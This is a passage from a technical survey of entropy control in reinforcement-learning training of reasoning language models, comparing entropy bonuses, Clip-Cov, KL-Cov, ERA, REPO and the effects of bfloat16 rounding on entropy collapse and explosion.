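Cui and colleagues limit this relation to training without an entropy or KL term, and they note that other studies saw different patterns. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37. Entropy dipped early and then hovered around that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and eventually passed that of a run without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without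 losing entropy. The formula also couldn't hold for label-free training that collapses, since a model that always answers "0" can have zero entropy and almost no correct answers.

The same study tried a negative entropy coefficient, which adds entropy minimisation to a verified reward. Ordinary training had already made the model more confident in both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. The negative coefficient made both problems worse, and a positive one reduced them. Label-free methods depend on that gap in confidence.

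### Choosing the size of an entropy bonus

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed entropy, 0.005 kept it stable without beating other methods, and 0.01 made it explode. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that 0.001 slowed the loss of entropy, and 0.002 made entropy climb steadily late in training.

The right coefficient for the entropy bonus also depends on the data. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same coefficient. Entropy fell on mathematics problems and exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code. Raising the upper clipping limit instead worked better in both cases. The bonus has a fixed weight, but the reward's effect on entropy varies, so a coefficient that works on one dataset, or early in a run, may fail on another dataset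 or later in the run.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that lower entropy most. By the covariance lemma, these are tokens that the model already gives high probability and that have high advantages. In one batch, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a few randomly chosen high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8 on seven mathematics tests with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points.

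### A guaranteed floor

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower limit on entropy by changing the probabilities used in the update. The method, ERA, samples responses as usual, then averages the entropy of the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each response. If this average is below a threshold and the response has a positive advantage, ERA multiplies the logits by k = 2 and divides the advantage by k before computing the gradient.

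Doubling the logits can raise entropy, even though it sharpens the distribution used to compute the gradient. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each token gets the same positive advantage A when sampled. With an ordinary policy gradient, the average update to each logit is zero. ERA samples from the original probabilities but computes the gradient as if they were 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The average update to each logit is then proportional to A × (original probability − sharpened probability), or −0.158A, +0.063A and +0.095A. This lowers the most likely token's logit and raises the other two, so entropy rises.

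Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ERA keeps entropy above a fixed constant. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy levelled off with ERA but collapsed with GRPO. The average score over six mathematics tests was 50.2 with ERA, 45.7 with GRPO, 46.6 with KL-Cov and 44.1 with Clip-Cov, so Clip-Cov's advantage over GRPO didn't hold for this model. The paper's headline gain of 37.4% on AIME 2025 is relative. The score rose from 12.3 to 16.9, which is between one and two more of the 30 problems solved per attempt.

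With a majority-vote reward, ERA's entropy floor would disappear when it is most needed, because ERA acts only on responses with a positive advantage, and there are none once all rollouts agree. A floor on token-level entropy also can't stop a model from giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote incoherent text before each boxed "1", and such text can have very high entropy.

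### Entropy-preserving policy gradients

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantages instead. Its method, REPO, subtracts β(ln p + H) from each token's advantage, where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that point. For the same three tokens and β = 0.1, this lowers the most likely token's advantage by 0.034 and raises the least likely one's by 0.058. A controller doubles the correction's strength when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, the correction changes sign. A second method, ADAPO, moves the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32 in the same way.

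Both methods outperformed the algorithms they modify on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating software. Entropy also affected how well a model could learn a second task. Models trained with GRPO on one of these tasks then learned the other poorly, while models trained with REPO kept improving.

Rounding errors can also affect entropy. Much training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds a value near −5 to the nearest 0.03. Exponentiating the rounded values makes the ratio between new and old probabilities slightly too large on average. Updates that raise a probability then reach the upper limit early, which is the opposite of the effect of asymmetric clipping. After Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise format, entropy rose rapidly under asymmetric clipping in the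 same task where it had previously fallen. Some reported entropy collapses may therefore be partly due to numerical errors. With the more precise format, plain RLOO gave their best AppWorld result without any explicit entropy control.

### Maximising entropy also ends in collapse

An objective that rewards only entropy is maximised when every token has the same probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy is then 11.9 nats per token, and the model writes random text. This is the only solution to pure entropy maximisation, whereas entropy minimisation has many solutions, including the perfect model. Tianle Wang's model improved for 60 steps when trained to raise its entropy on one prompt, so, as with minimisation, we can infer little from early gains about how training will end.

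No published experiment appears to have followed pure entropy maximisation to that end. But models also collapse as entropy rises in training that rewards correct answers, which *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls "entropy explosion". In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a small Llama model learning to shop on a simulated website abruptly lost most of its reward after entropy spiked. The label-free method ERPO had the same problem on code when Xu and colleagues removed its entropy ceiling.

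In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether rising entropy helps cause these collapses or is only a symptom. They estimated how much each token's update would change entropy and discarded some of the updates, using four combinations of model and dataset in which ordinary training with verified rewards collapsed. Discarding the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four runs stable. When they also discarded those that would lower it most, all four collapsed sooner than with no filter. On MATH500, for example, Gemma3-4B collapsed after about 250 updates instead of 500. Both filters reduce the amount of training, so that reduction can't explain why only the first one helped.
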